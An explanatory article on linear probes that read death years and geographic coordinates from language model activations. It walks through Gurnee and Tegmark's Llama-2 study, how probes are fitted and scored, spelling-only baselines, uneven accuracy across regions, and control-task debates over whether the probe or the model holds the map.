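# Linear probes for the dates of events and locations of places in language models

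## What is a linear probe, and how does it read a date or a place?

A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts a known quantity from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers fit it after the network is trained, without changing the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to find grammatical and semantic properties in word vectors. The method is now a standard tool for studying large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues.

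Probes can also target facts about the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran names such as "Cleopatra" and "Caspian Sea" through Meta's Llama-2 models and fitted probes to predict when the person died or where the place is. They took the probes' accuracy as evidence that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model, roughly an internal representation with the same structure as the things that text describes. Other researchers doubt that the predictions show that much, and much of the disagreement is about how a probe works.

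### From a name to an activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has about 32,000 entries. The chunks often mean nothing on their own. For example, Llama-2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*).

For each token the model holds a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. The list passes through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest model), and each layer adds something to it. The list at one token and one layer is an activation. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as

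x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where x(i, ℓ) is the activation of token i after layer ℓ. The term a comes from attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The term m comes from a small network, the MLP, that works on each token separately. Because layers only ever add, the activation at layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything that the first 20 layers have contributed. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a channel through which all the model's components exchange information. Probes for dates and places read the residual stream.

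Attention in these models lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the probe reads the last token of a name. In "St. Peter's Basilica", for example, "St." could be the start of "St. Louis", and "St. Peter" could refer to the apostle or be the start of "St. Petersburg". Only the final token of "Basilica" can draw on the whole name.

Geva and colleagues tested where knowledge about a named subject builds up in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They converted activations into scores over the model's vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and measured the share that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the last token of the subject's name, this share rose through the layers to nearly half, far higher than at the other positions they checked. For the average of the name's token vectors before the first layer, the share was about 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in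 GPT-J. By switching off parts of the model, they found that the MLPs in the early layers produce most of the increase.

Feucht and colleagues found a matching effect in Llama-2. They fitted linear probes to recover the tokens just before a given position. In the early layers, the accuracy of these probes drops sharply at the last token of a name, but not at other tokens. The researchers hypothesize that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole name. A model can sometimes identify the entity before the last token, though. For example, "The", "E" and "iff" may be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower.

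Researchers run each name through the model, alone or after a short prompt, and save the activation at its last token for every layer. Each layer then has its own table of activations and its own probe. The choice of layer matters because at the very start of the model, the activation holds only the last fragment of the name. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran the probes for places and historical figures and found that 97% of the names span more than one token in the openly released Pythia models, with a median of three.

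### Features as directions

A regression this simple can succeed only if the model lays out the information in a simple way. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that it does. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function that gives every text a number, for instance how positive its sentiment is or whether it is about dogs. Under the hypothesis each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and the activation is a sum:

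activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

Here z₁ is the first feature's value for this text, and a₁ is that feature's direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation would lie far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak" at the same time.

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which all features are directions, and a weak one, in which some are. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list several counterexamples to the strong version, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that the failed case was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a location inside it, a feature, a set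 of test data and a tolerated error. For example, instead of claiming that language models represent time linearly, a paper could claim that a linear function of Llama-2-7B's activations at layer 20 predicts the years of death of a given set of people to within a given error.

Garg and colleagues also distinguish storing a feature linearly from being able to read it linearly. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) would respond to happy texts as well as to texts about cats. The weights (1, −1) give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so they isolate the "cat" feature even though they point in a different direction from the one that stores it. Likewise, a probe fitted to years finds the weights that read the year best, but the model may store the year along a different direction.

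Gurnee and Tegmark note that most of the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis concerns features that are either present or absent, or that fall into categories. To read a yes-or-no feature, a linear probe only needs the two groups to fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and distances along the direction need not mean anything. Reading a year of death also requires those distances to be roughly proportional to time, so the step from 1500 to 1600 must be about as long as the step from 1800 to 1900, for kings, painters and chemists alike. Longitude has a further problem because it wraps around, so a linear probe has to put two neighbouring islands on either side of the 180° meridian at opposite ends of its scale.

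### Fitting the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark fit their probes by ridge regression, which looks for weights W that make the errors small while keeping the weights themselves small. In symbols, it minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², and the solution is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

A is the table of activations, with one row for each name and one column for each number in the activation. Y holds the true answers, with one column for a year or two for latitude and longitude. When Y has two columns, W contains a separate set of weights for each. I is the identity matrix. The number λ controls how strongly large weights are penalized. The penalty matters because the probe has thousands of weights, enough to fit chance patterns in the training names. A larger λ shrinks the weights and usually pulls the predictions towards the average.

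Leave-one-out cross-validation chooses λ. For each candidate value, the procedure fits the probe on all the training names but one, predicts the date or place of the missing name, and repeats this for every name. It keeps the value with the smallest total error. This doesn't require tens of thousands of separate fits, because in ridge regression the error on a left-out name equals its error when the probe is fitted on all the training names, divided by 1 − h, where h measures how strongly the name's true date or place influences its own prediction. Barenholtz tried 29 values of λ, from 0.01 to 100,000. The names used to test the probe play no part in choosing λ.

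The formula has no constant term, so it predicts the year 0 when the activation is zero. Researchers can fix this by subtracting the average year before fitting the probe, or by fitting a constant as well, as Barenholtz did.

In an example model with a single direction, three people have activations of −1, 0 and 1 and died in 1500, 1700 and 1900. Subtracting the average year, 1700, gives −200, 0 and 200. Then AᵀA = 2 and AᵀY = 400, so the weight is 400/(2 + λ). This is 200 years per unit of activation when λ = 0 and 160 when λ = 0.5.

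Cross-validation would select λ = 0, since the three points lie exactly on a line. With λ = 0.5, the probe's dates for the first and last person are each off by 40 years. Both have h = 0.4, so the error for either one when left out of the fit is 40/(1 − 0.4), or about 67 years.

Three new people then test the probe:

| Activation | True year of death | Predicted, λ = 0 | Predicted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
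| −0.4 | 1600 | 1620 | 1636 |
| 0.6 | 1800 | 1820 | 1796 |
| 0.5 | 1850 | 1800 | 1780 |

### Scoring the predictions

The most common score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions explain. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their mean. For λ = 0, the errors of 20, 20 and 50 years have squares that add up to 3,300. The squared distances of the true years from their mean of 1750 add up to 35,000, so R² is 1 − 3,300/35,000, or about 0.91. With λ = 0.5 it falls to 0.82. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

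The probe puts the second and third person in the wrong order, despite its high R² of 0.91. The mistake barely lowers R² because most of the variance comes from the gap between the person who died in 1600 and the other two. Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order of the predictions with that of the true values, is 0.5. Changing λ does not correct the order, because with one direction the penalty rescales all the predictions together.

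Likewise, a probe can be decades off for most of Gurnee and Tegmark's historical figures and still have a high R², because the figures died over a span of 3,000 years. R² can also be low when the Spearman correlation is high. If every prediction in the example were exactly 500 years too late, the Spearman correlation would be 1 and R² would be about −20.

Places need another kind of score, because an error of 500 km is far more serious on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. A prediction 500 km from New York may have gone past Boston or Washington, while much of Siberia has few places within that distance that anyone would confuse. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore use the proximity error. An entity is the place, person, artwork or event that a name refers to, and its proximity error is the share of entities whose predictions lie closer to its true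 position than its own prediction does. The best score is 0, and chance gives 0.5.

It also works for years. In the example with λ = 0, the prediction for the person who died in 1600 is 20 years off, but neither of the other two predictions is closer to 1600, so the error is 0. The prediction for the person who died in 1800 is 1820, but the third person's prediction is exactly 1800, so one of the two other predictions is closer and the error is 0.5. The third person's error is also 0.5, and the average is about 0.33.

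A remote town can have a proximity error of 0 even when its prediction is 1,000 km off, as long as no other prediction is closer to the town's true location. The score also depends on which other names are in the dataset.

### Decodable is not the same as used

A good score on new names shows that a linear function can decode the year or location from the activations, but not whether the model uses that information. Belinkov explains that researchers fit the probe after the model has learned to predict text, and nothing connects the probe to what the model goes on to write. Barez and colleagues add that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Gurnee and Tegmark give the same warning about their own probes.

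To test whether a model uses the probe's direction, researchers can change the activation and see how the output changes. One method, amnesic probing, subtracts from each activation its component along that direction. In the example above, this would set everyone's activation to 0, and the probe would answer 1700 for every person. If the model could still complete a sentence about when each of them died as well as before, that would be evidence against its relying on this direction.

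Experiments of this kind on grammar have given mixed results. Belinkov describes work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations and found that removing a property sometimes has little effect on the model, even if the property is easy to decode. In an earlier experiment, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations, and the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects.

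An unchanged output after a removal test proves little, because the model may hold the same information in a second place. A failed probe is also poor evidence that information is missing, according to *Representation in large language models* (2025). For example, a model can arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single straight line can read in order.

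## How accurately can dates and locations be read, and from which models?

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on six datasets, three with locations to predict and three with dates, containing 186,669 names, titles and headlines in total.

| Dataset | Entries | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Cities, natural features, buildings and other structures | DBpedia |
| United States | 29,997 | Cities, counties, zip codes, colleges, natural features, structures | DBpedia and a census data site |
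| New York City | 19,838 | Schools, places of worship, stations, bridges, public housing | The city government's open data |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | People who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD | A published dataset of 1.22 million notable people |
| Art and entertainment | 31,321 | Songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 | DBpedia |
| Headlines | 28,389 | *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020 | A published collection of headlines |

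### Filters and test sets

DBpedia is a public database of facts from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped places and artworks whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, assuming that a language model has seen little text about a place that hardly anyone looks up. For historical figures, they kept the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. They measured fame by the person's number in the Wikidata database, which they call an imperfect measure. At most 3,500 of the 37,539 figures therefore died in the twentieth century. Many decades must have far fewer than 350 people, since 300 full decades would give 105,000.

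The other filters removed ambiguous entries. The United States has 31 Washington Counties, so Gurnee and Tegmark kept a duplicated name only if the largest place had at least twice the population of the next. To keep events with a definite date, they used only headlines from the first ten pages of the print edition and from five news desks, and dropped those with a question mark. The headline "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", for example, points to the pandemic year of 2020.

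Gurnee and Tegmark also reworded many names. About a quarter of the world places ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so the last token would have belonged to the state. They changed such names to the form "Iowa's Dallas County". Many songs and books have generic titles, so they put the creator first, as in "Stephen King's It".

The places in the world dataset come from English Wikipedia, so English-speaking countries are overrepresented. The United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the dataset than any other country, and Gurnee and Tegmark warn that such imbalances could affect the probes. For example, a probe could learn to predict locations closer to Britain for anything that resembles a station.

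A probe's score is meaningful only if the test names don't contain clues it learned from the training names. For example, if "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" is in the training set and another Queen song is in the test set, the probe could date the second song from the band's name alone. To prevent this, Gurnee and Tegmark put all works by one creator in the same set. They did the same for New York locations that belong to one complex, such as the buildings of New York University.

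Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked the released data and confirmed that the splits follow these rules. (This is a different Garg from the first author of the paper on storing features.) Garg also refitted the New York City probe for the smallest Llama-2 model and got an R² of 0.218, compared with the published 0.219.

### Accuracy by dataset and model size

The Llama-2 models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the R² of the linear probes on the test names, at a layer 60% of the way through each model. Barenholtz notes that the figure for places is the average of the R² values for latitude and longitude.

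| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.45 |

An R² of 0.911 means that the typical error is about 30% of the standard deviation of the true values. With the 70B model, the error is about 41% for historical figures and 80% for New York City. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks hardly improved the results.

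The R² for New York is low partly because the locations are close together. Errors of a few tens of kilometres would still give an R² of almost 1 on the world map, but they can reduce it to 0 within one city. Most of the New York locations are also obscure, so Gurnee and Tegmark expected a poor result. They note that the largest model's relative advantage over the others is greatest there, and suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities.

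Pranjal Garg predicted the same locations and dates without a language model (last column of the table). The method counts every sequence of two to four characters in a name and fits regressions to the counts, using the same training and test names. Some names contain clues, such as "Iowa" in a county's name or the borough in a New York school's name. For New York, spelling alone gives an R² of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The 70B model's 0.359 is inside that interval, and the 7B model's 0.219 is below it. So the New York scores are not evidence that the models hold a map of the city, and the larger model could score higher because it uses the clues in the names better.

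For the other datasets, the probes clearly predict better than spelling does. On world places, spelling leaves 39% of the variance unexplained, and the 70B probe explains about three quarters of that remainder. It explains 58% of the remainder for historical figures and 54% for headlines, where the 7B probe explains only 21%. Spelling predicts worst on art and entertainment, possibly because the split by creator prevents a probe from applying clues from one work by an artist to another. The 70B probe adds the most on that dataset, explaining 86% of the remainder. These shares are approximate, because a better method might extract more information from the spelling.

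Scores rise on every dataset from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The gain is smallest for world places (0.03), where the 7B model already scores 0.881, and largest for headlines (0.18).

### Accuracy by layer

The R² of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes rises smoothly through about the first half of the layers and then levels off. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that the early layers build up information about a subject. The choice of a layer at 60% depth is not critical, because R² is already nearly flat there.

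Gurnee and Tegmark also probed six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores follow the same pattern across the layers but are much lower than Llama-2's. Size cannot explain the gap, since the largest Pythia model is about as big as the smallest Llama-2 model. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the cause is the amount of training text, which was about 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia. They did not test this, and the two families also differ in the mix of texts and in how they split words into tokens.

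### The effect of the prompt

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name alone and then with a question in front of it, such as "What is the latitude and longitude of". For some places they also added that the location was in the United States or New York, because a name like "City Hall" is ambiguous. Neither change made much difference to the probes' accuracy. They had reason to expect this, because the model processes a name without access to the text after it, so it does best to encode information useful for any question that might follow.

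Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the probes' scores more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected. Writing the names in capitals also lowered them, but less. Capitals usually change how a name splits into tokens, and probably make it harder for the model to combine those tokens into a familiar name. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the representations as fairly robust to prompting, which is accurate for ordinary prompts but not for prompts with random tokens.

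Adding a full stop to a headline and reading the activation there clearly improved the predictions of its date. For example, one headline about pilgrims ends in "Hajj", an event that happens every year, and the clue to the year is the earlier phrase "Socially Distanced". The activation at "Hajj" can draw on that phrase, but the activation at the full stop seems to contain more of the sentence's meaning.

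### Other model families

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, repeated the test for world places on many more models. They put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" and held back a fifth of the names for testing. The models included GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo, Pythia and Llama-2, which continue a text from left to right, and encoders such as BERT, which see the whole text and learn by filling in missing words.

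Accuracy increased with size in both kinds of model, and even very small models gave a recognisable world map. But BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, was as accurate as a Pythia model three times its size. The multilingual encoder XLM-R did worse than comparable models, and the multilingual mGPT models did slightly worse than Pythia. This is surprising, because multilingual text should cover more of the world.

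A larger model also has longer activations, which give the probe more weights to fit. Godey and colleagues tested whether this explains the gains by joining each activation to a copy of itself. The scores became slightly worse, and they concluded that activation length alone does not produce the improvement. The test is weak because, in ridge regression, duplicating the activation is equivalent to halving the penalty λ, so the probe gets no new numbers to combine. The longer activations of a large model do contain new numbers, which could help a probe even if the model's geography were no better organised.

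Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, also found readable locations in DeBERTa, an encoder, and in GPT-Neo. Abdi, Hermosillo Valadez and Yerebakan (2024), in *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models*, gave Llama-2 the names of 117 anatomical landmarks and trained probes on 70% of them to predict their positions in a three-dimensional atlas of the human body. On the remaining landmarks, the average error was 8.3 units for the 7B model and 6.9 for the 70B model. Guessing that each landmark was in the same position as the one with the most similar name gave an average error of 20.7. The difference between the two models is less certain than their advantage over this baseline, because only about 35 landmarks were in the test set and the errors varied widely. Accuracy levelled off at about 20% of the model's depth, earlier than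 for places and dates, and prompts again made little difference.

### Accuracy is uneven across countries

Accuracy varies widely by region, which the average scores do not show. Godey and colleagues mapped the errors of a Pythia model with about a billion parameters and found that it did worst in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and best around the latitudes of Europe and North America. Larger Pythia models were more accurate on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink significantly.

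They compared countries using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every country has the same average error and approaches 1 if one country accounts for all the error. It rose with model size, so they concluded that larger models are more geographically biased.

That conclusion depends on measuring inequality in relative terms. The Gini coefficient can rise even when errors fall in every country. Suppose a small model has an average error of 1 in one country and 3 in another, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If a larger model reduces the errors to 0.5 and 2, the gap between the countries narrows from 2 to 1.5, but the coefficient rises to 0.3 because the error fell by half in the first country and by only a third in the second.

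The gains from size also seem uneven in Gurnee and Tegmark's results. The proximity error for world places, averaged so that each country counts equally, was 0.071 for the 7B model, 0.068 for the 13B model and 0.071 for the 70B model. The R² for the same places, which weights each place equally, rose from 0.881 for the 7B model to 0.911 for the 70B model. The larger models may have improved mainly in countries with many places in the dataset, but this explanation is tentative because the two measures differ in other ways too.

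To look for causes of the errors, Godey and colleagues counted country names in a sample of the Pile, the text Pythia was trained on, and found 15 million mentions covering 98% of the countries. They counted country names rather than place names because many place names are ambiguous, such as Fully, a town in Switzerland. Places in countries with more mentions tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was mild and, for the smallest model, not statistically significant. A place's population did not correlate with its error, even though populous countries appear more often in the text. Southern places had larger errors, but this pattern weakened slowly as the models grew.

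The amount of text about a country is a plausible cause of these differences, but the probe could also contribute. The dataset contains more places from English-speaking countries, so the probe has more examples to learn their locations from. Ridge regression also pulls predictions towards the average location, which is likely to be in the Northern Hemisphere, so it would cause the largest errors for places such as New Zealand or Chile. Godey and colleagues did not separate these effects from gaps in what the models have learned. Fitting the probe on equal numbers of places from each country would be one way to do so.

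### How old are the probed models?

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from old models. Meta released Llama-2 in July 2023, and the other families in Godey and colleagues' study are about as old or older. Pranjal Garg's 2026 re-examination still relied on the Llama-2 scores. The companies with the strongest current models do not publish their weights, so outside researchers cannot fit probes to their activations.

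Some researchers have probed newer open models, but with much less data or for a different purpose. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen3, Llama-3, Gemma-2, Phi and Mistral families. They fitted ridge probes to activations for phrases of the form "The city of [name]". The R² for latitude and longitude was between 0.43 and 0.68 in every model. It dropped to near zero when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so the scores don't come merely from fitting many weights.

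These scores are lower than Llama-2's, but the comparison is unfair because Wu and colleagues used only 45 cities. With five-fold cross-validation, each probe trained on 36 cities and was tested on the other nine, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's probes trained on tens of thousands of names. The small sample may also explain why model size made no clear difference. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.56 and 0.67. Coordinates can still be read from models released in 2024 and 2025, but this experiment didn't test whether those models would do better than Llama-2 on the six datasets.

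*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) tests relations between places instead of coordinates. It fits linear classifiers to the activations of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with at most 8 billion parameters. The classifiers answer questions about direction, distance and borders between wards (small electoral areas) in British metropolitan districts, such as whether Prescot is west of Todmorden. For most of the models, they worked reasonably well on relations and regions outside their training data, but they did consistently worse for the Mistral models. In Wu and colleagues' test, the Mistral models' scores for large cities were similar to the others'. So linear probes may find the rough position of a famous city in a model's activations but still do poorly at relating two little-known wards.

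Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the most recent models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. They trained small neural networks to predict the coordinates of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London from the models' activations on the listings' descriptions. The networks were less accurate on the original models than on versions that had received extra training on locations and descriptions. When Chu and colleagues clustered the original models' activations and plotted the clusters on a map of Los Angeles, they were scattered almost at random.

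This is consistent with the results for world places, since the listings lie within a single city and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes also did worst on New York. It suggests that models released since Llama-2 have not automatically acquired a clear map of a large city.

### Time and place in commercial embedding models

Some companies sell access to embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search. Customers receive the vector but cannot see the model's activations. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for dates and places in these vectors without fitting a regression.

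Their method needs only a few examples, called seeds. To find a time axis, they choose K pairs of texts, each with one early and one late text. They subtract one vector from the other in each pair and add up the differences:

d = (p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + … + (p_K − q_K)

The hope is that everything except time cancels out. Each remaining text's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and d. The scores put the texts in an estimated chronological order but don't give their dates. Feuerstein and colleagues compare this order with the true one using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect order scores 1 and a random one about 0. In the earlier example of three people, in which the probe swapped two of them, τ would be 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33.

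The first test used the State of the Union addresses that US presidents gave from 1988 to 2019, with the speeches furthest apart in time as seeds. With three seed pairs, τ was 0.79 for Voyage AI's voyage-lite-01 and 0.59 for OpenAI's ada-002. With a single pair, the scores were unstable. The scores also changed when the test used only one party's speeches. The Voyage model scored 0.87 for Republicans and 0.71 for Democrats, while ada-002 scored 0.72 and 0.80. These party scores come from few speeches, since each party had only about 16 and six of those served as seeds.

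A larger test used articles from the world section of a newspaper between May 2020 and October 2025. Feuerstein and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the articles from each day, and then chose seeds in three ways:

- the earliest and the latest days;
- random days, sorted so that the earlier half formed one end of the axis and the later half the other;
- random days in no particular order, as a control.

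Using the earliest and latest days as seeds gave high correlations for every model, and using sorted random days did even better when there were many of them. The unsorted control did far worse, so the method isn't just finding patterns in noise. Axes worked better when their seeds were close in time to the days they had to order. An axis ordered the days between its seeds well, but it could not reliably order days before the first seed or after the last.

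Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis follows gradual changes in what the news is about. This would explain why it fails outside the range of the seeds, because the topics that separate 2021 from 2023 may not separate 2024 from 2025. Changes in vocabulary and grammar could also contribute. In preliminary tests, the axis still worked after the researchers masked years, events and people's names in the texts.

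The test on places used famous locations and UNESCO World Heritage sites, with only the name as input. On Google's text-embedding-004 with two pairs of seeds, τ was 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude, and the Pearson correlation was 0.796 and 0.941. These figures are not comparable with the R² of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, because τ measures agreement in order, the Pearson correlation measures agreement with a straight line, and the places are among the best known in the world. Some predictions were badly wrong. The Statue of Liberty was placed far from New York, perhaps because it has replicas in many countries, or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

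Feuerstein and colleagues also used the same model to test whether longitude forms a loop. They took well-known populated places from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, split the globe at Manhattan, Budapest and Tokyo, and used a separate axis for each stretch. The τ was 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.848 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. The Pacific stretch crosses the 180° meridian, where a model with one straight scale for longitude should get the order wrong. Feuerstein and colleagues take the high τ there as a sign that the model may represent longitude as a circle.

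The evidence for a circle is weak. The inputs included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so the country's name alone could be enough for an axis to separate American cities from Japanese ones. The country's name wouldn't order the cities within the United States, but an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan could do that just by contrasting the west coast with the east.

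## Could the probe be learning the map instead of the model?

Gurnee and Tegmark train their probes on the true dates and coordinates. The probe for world places is trained on about 32,000 names. It has 4,096 weights each for latitude and longitude with the smallest Llama-2 model, and 8,192 each with the largest. A sceptic can therefore say that the map comes from the fitting, since the regression is given the true map and has thousands of weights with which to reproduce it from whatever the activations contain. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that this many weights allow "substantial memorization".

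A probe could memorise individual names. If it had as many weights as training names, it could fit any answers exactly, even random ones. With 32,000 names, 8,192 weights and no regularisation, it would explain about 26% of the variance in random coordinates on its training names. But it would explain none of the variance on new names, which all the published scores come from, so memorisation cannot account for those scores.

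The more serious worry is that the probe learns a general rule that turns some other information into a position. For example, if the activations encode which country a place is in, the probe can learn each country's location from the training names and apply it to new names. It would then score well even if the model had no map.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the same problem in probes for grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* proposed giving the probe a second task that the language model cannot have learned. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, from the activation for each word in a text. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary one random tag wherever it occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. A probe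 can get these tags right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. Accuracies are in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
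| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its advantage on the real tags could come from memorising words. Linear probes can memorise too, since this one got 71% of the random tags right. Barez and colleagues write that low selectivity leaves researchers unable to tell whether the probe exploited spurious features. It does not prove that the model lacks the information.

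Hewitt and Liang also found that regularising a probe until it does about as well on test data as on training data, the usual way of restraining it, does not make it selective. This applies to the place and date probes, because cross-validation chooses the penalty λ only for accurate predictions. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) write in *Position* that, as far as they know, nobody has carefully studied the choice of λ in this kind of work.

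### Control tasks for places and dates

No published study appears to have run a control task on Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets, and the original method would reveal little there. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for words that also occur in its training data, because random answers have no pattern that carries over to new words. Words recur in running text, but each place or person in these datasets appears essentially once, in either the training set or the test set. A probe trained on random coordinates or dates would therefore get a test R² of about 0 at best, and selectivity would equal the ordinary R².

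Wu and colleagues' test with shuffled coordinates has the same limit. It rules out chance fits, but a probe that converts countries into coordinates would also pass.

A more demanding control would shuffle whole countries, for example by giving every place in France coordinates in Peru. A probe that only looks up countries should do about as well on the shuffled map as on the real one. If the model itself stores neighbouring countries close together, the real map should be easier to fit, especially for a probe with few weights.

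Random-label controls do exist for other spatial probes. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) reports linear probes on two InternVL models, which answer questions about images. The probes were trained on 800 examples to choose between four options in a spatial task. At the best layer, they were right every time with the real images, but only 11% and 21% of the time with blank ones. The researchers also retrained the probes on shuffled labels and concluded that neither probe capacity nor memorised labels could explain the accuracy.

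### Is the distinction a real one?

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether selectivity measures only the probe. It repeated the random-tag task on a model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods it tried. If the control task measured only the probe, changing the model should have made no difference. A low selectivity may therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can identify a word from its activations.

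Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, go further and call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. In their account, a probe estimates mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the property and R is the activation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before one sees the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A bad probe gives too high an estimate of the remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the closest estimate. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can find, however complex.

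The same mathematics implies that a model's activations cannot contain more information than the text they are computed from. The name "Caspian Sea" already picks out one place, and anyone with an atlas could look up its coordinates. By this measure, Llama-2 adds no information about the location. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and say that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

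A probe can learn from other sentences that "dog" is a noun, but it can't learn where Tashkent is from the coordinates of Lima and Oslo unless the name contains a clue. Pranjal Garg explains that nobody can estimate the best possible score on these datasets because predicting a city's location takes knowledge that the probe's training data can't supply. This knowledge has to come from the language model's training.

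### The same probe on poorer inputs

If a probe's accuracy came mostly from fitting its weights, probes should also do well on inputs that contain less information. Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe, with 4,096 weights per target, at several layers of Llama-2-7B. Layer 0 is the vector for the name's last token before the model processes it.

| Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
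|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Layer 0, average of all the name's tokens | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Layer 24, last token | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The probe has the same number of weights and the same training names in every row, so its capacity cannot explain the rise in R², which must come from the model's layers. Averaging the tokens also rules out the explanation that layer 0 does badly only because it is missing most of the name.

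Garg's predictions from spelling are a similar check with more powerful learners. Besides ridge regression, Garg tried a neural network and two versions of boosted decision trees, and picked the best on validation data. The learners were trained on the same names and correct answers as the probes, but they scored lower than the linear probes on Llama-2-7B on every dataset except New York City.

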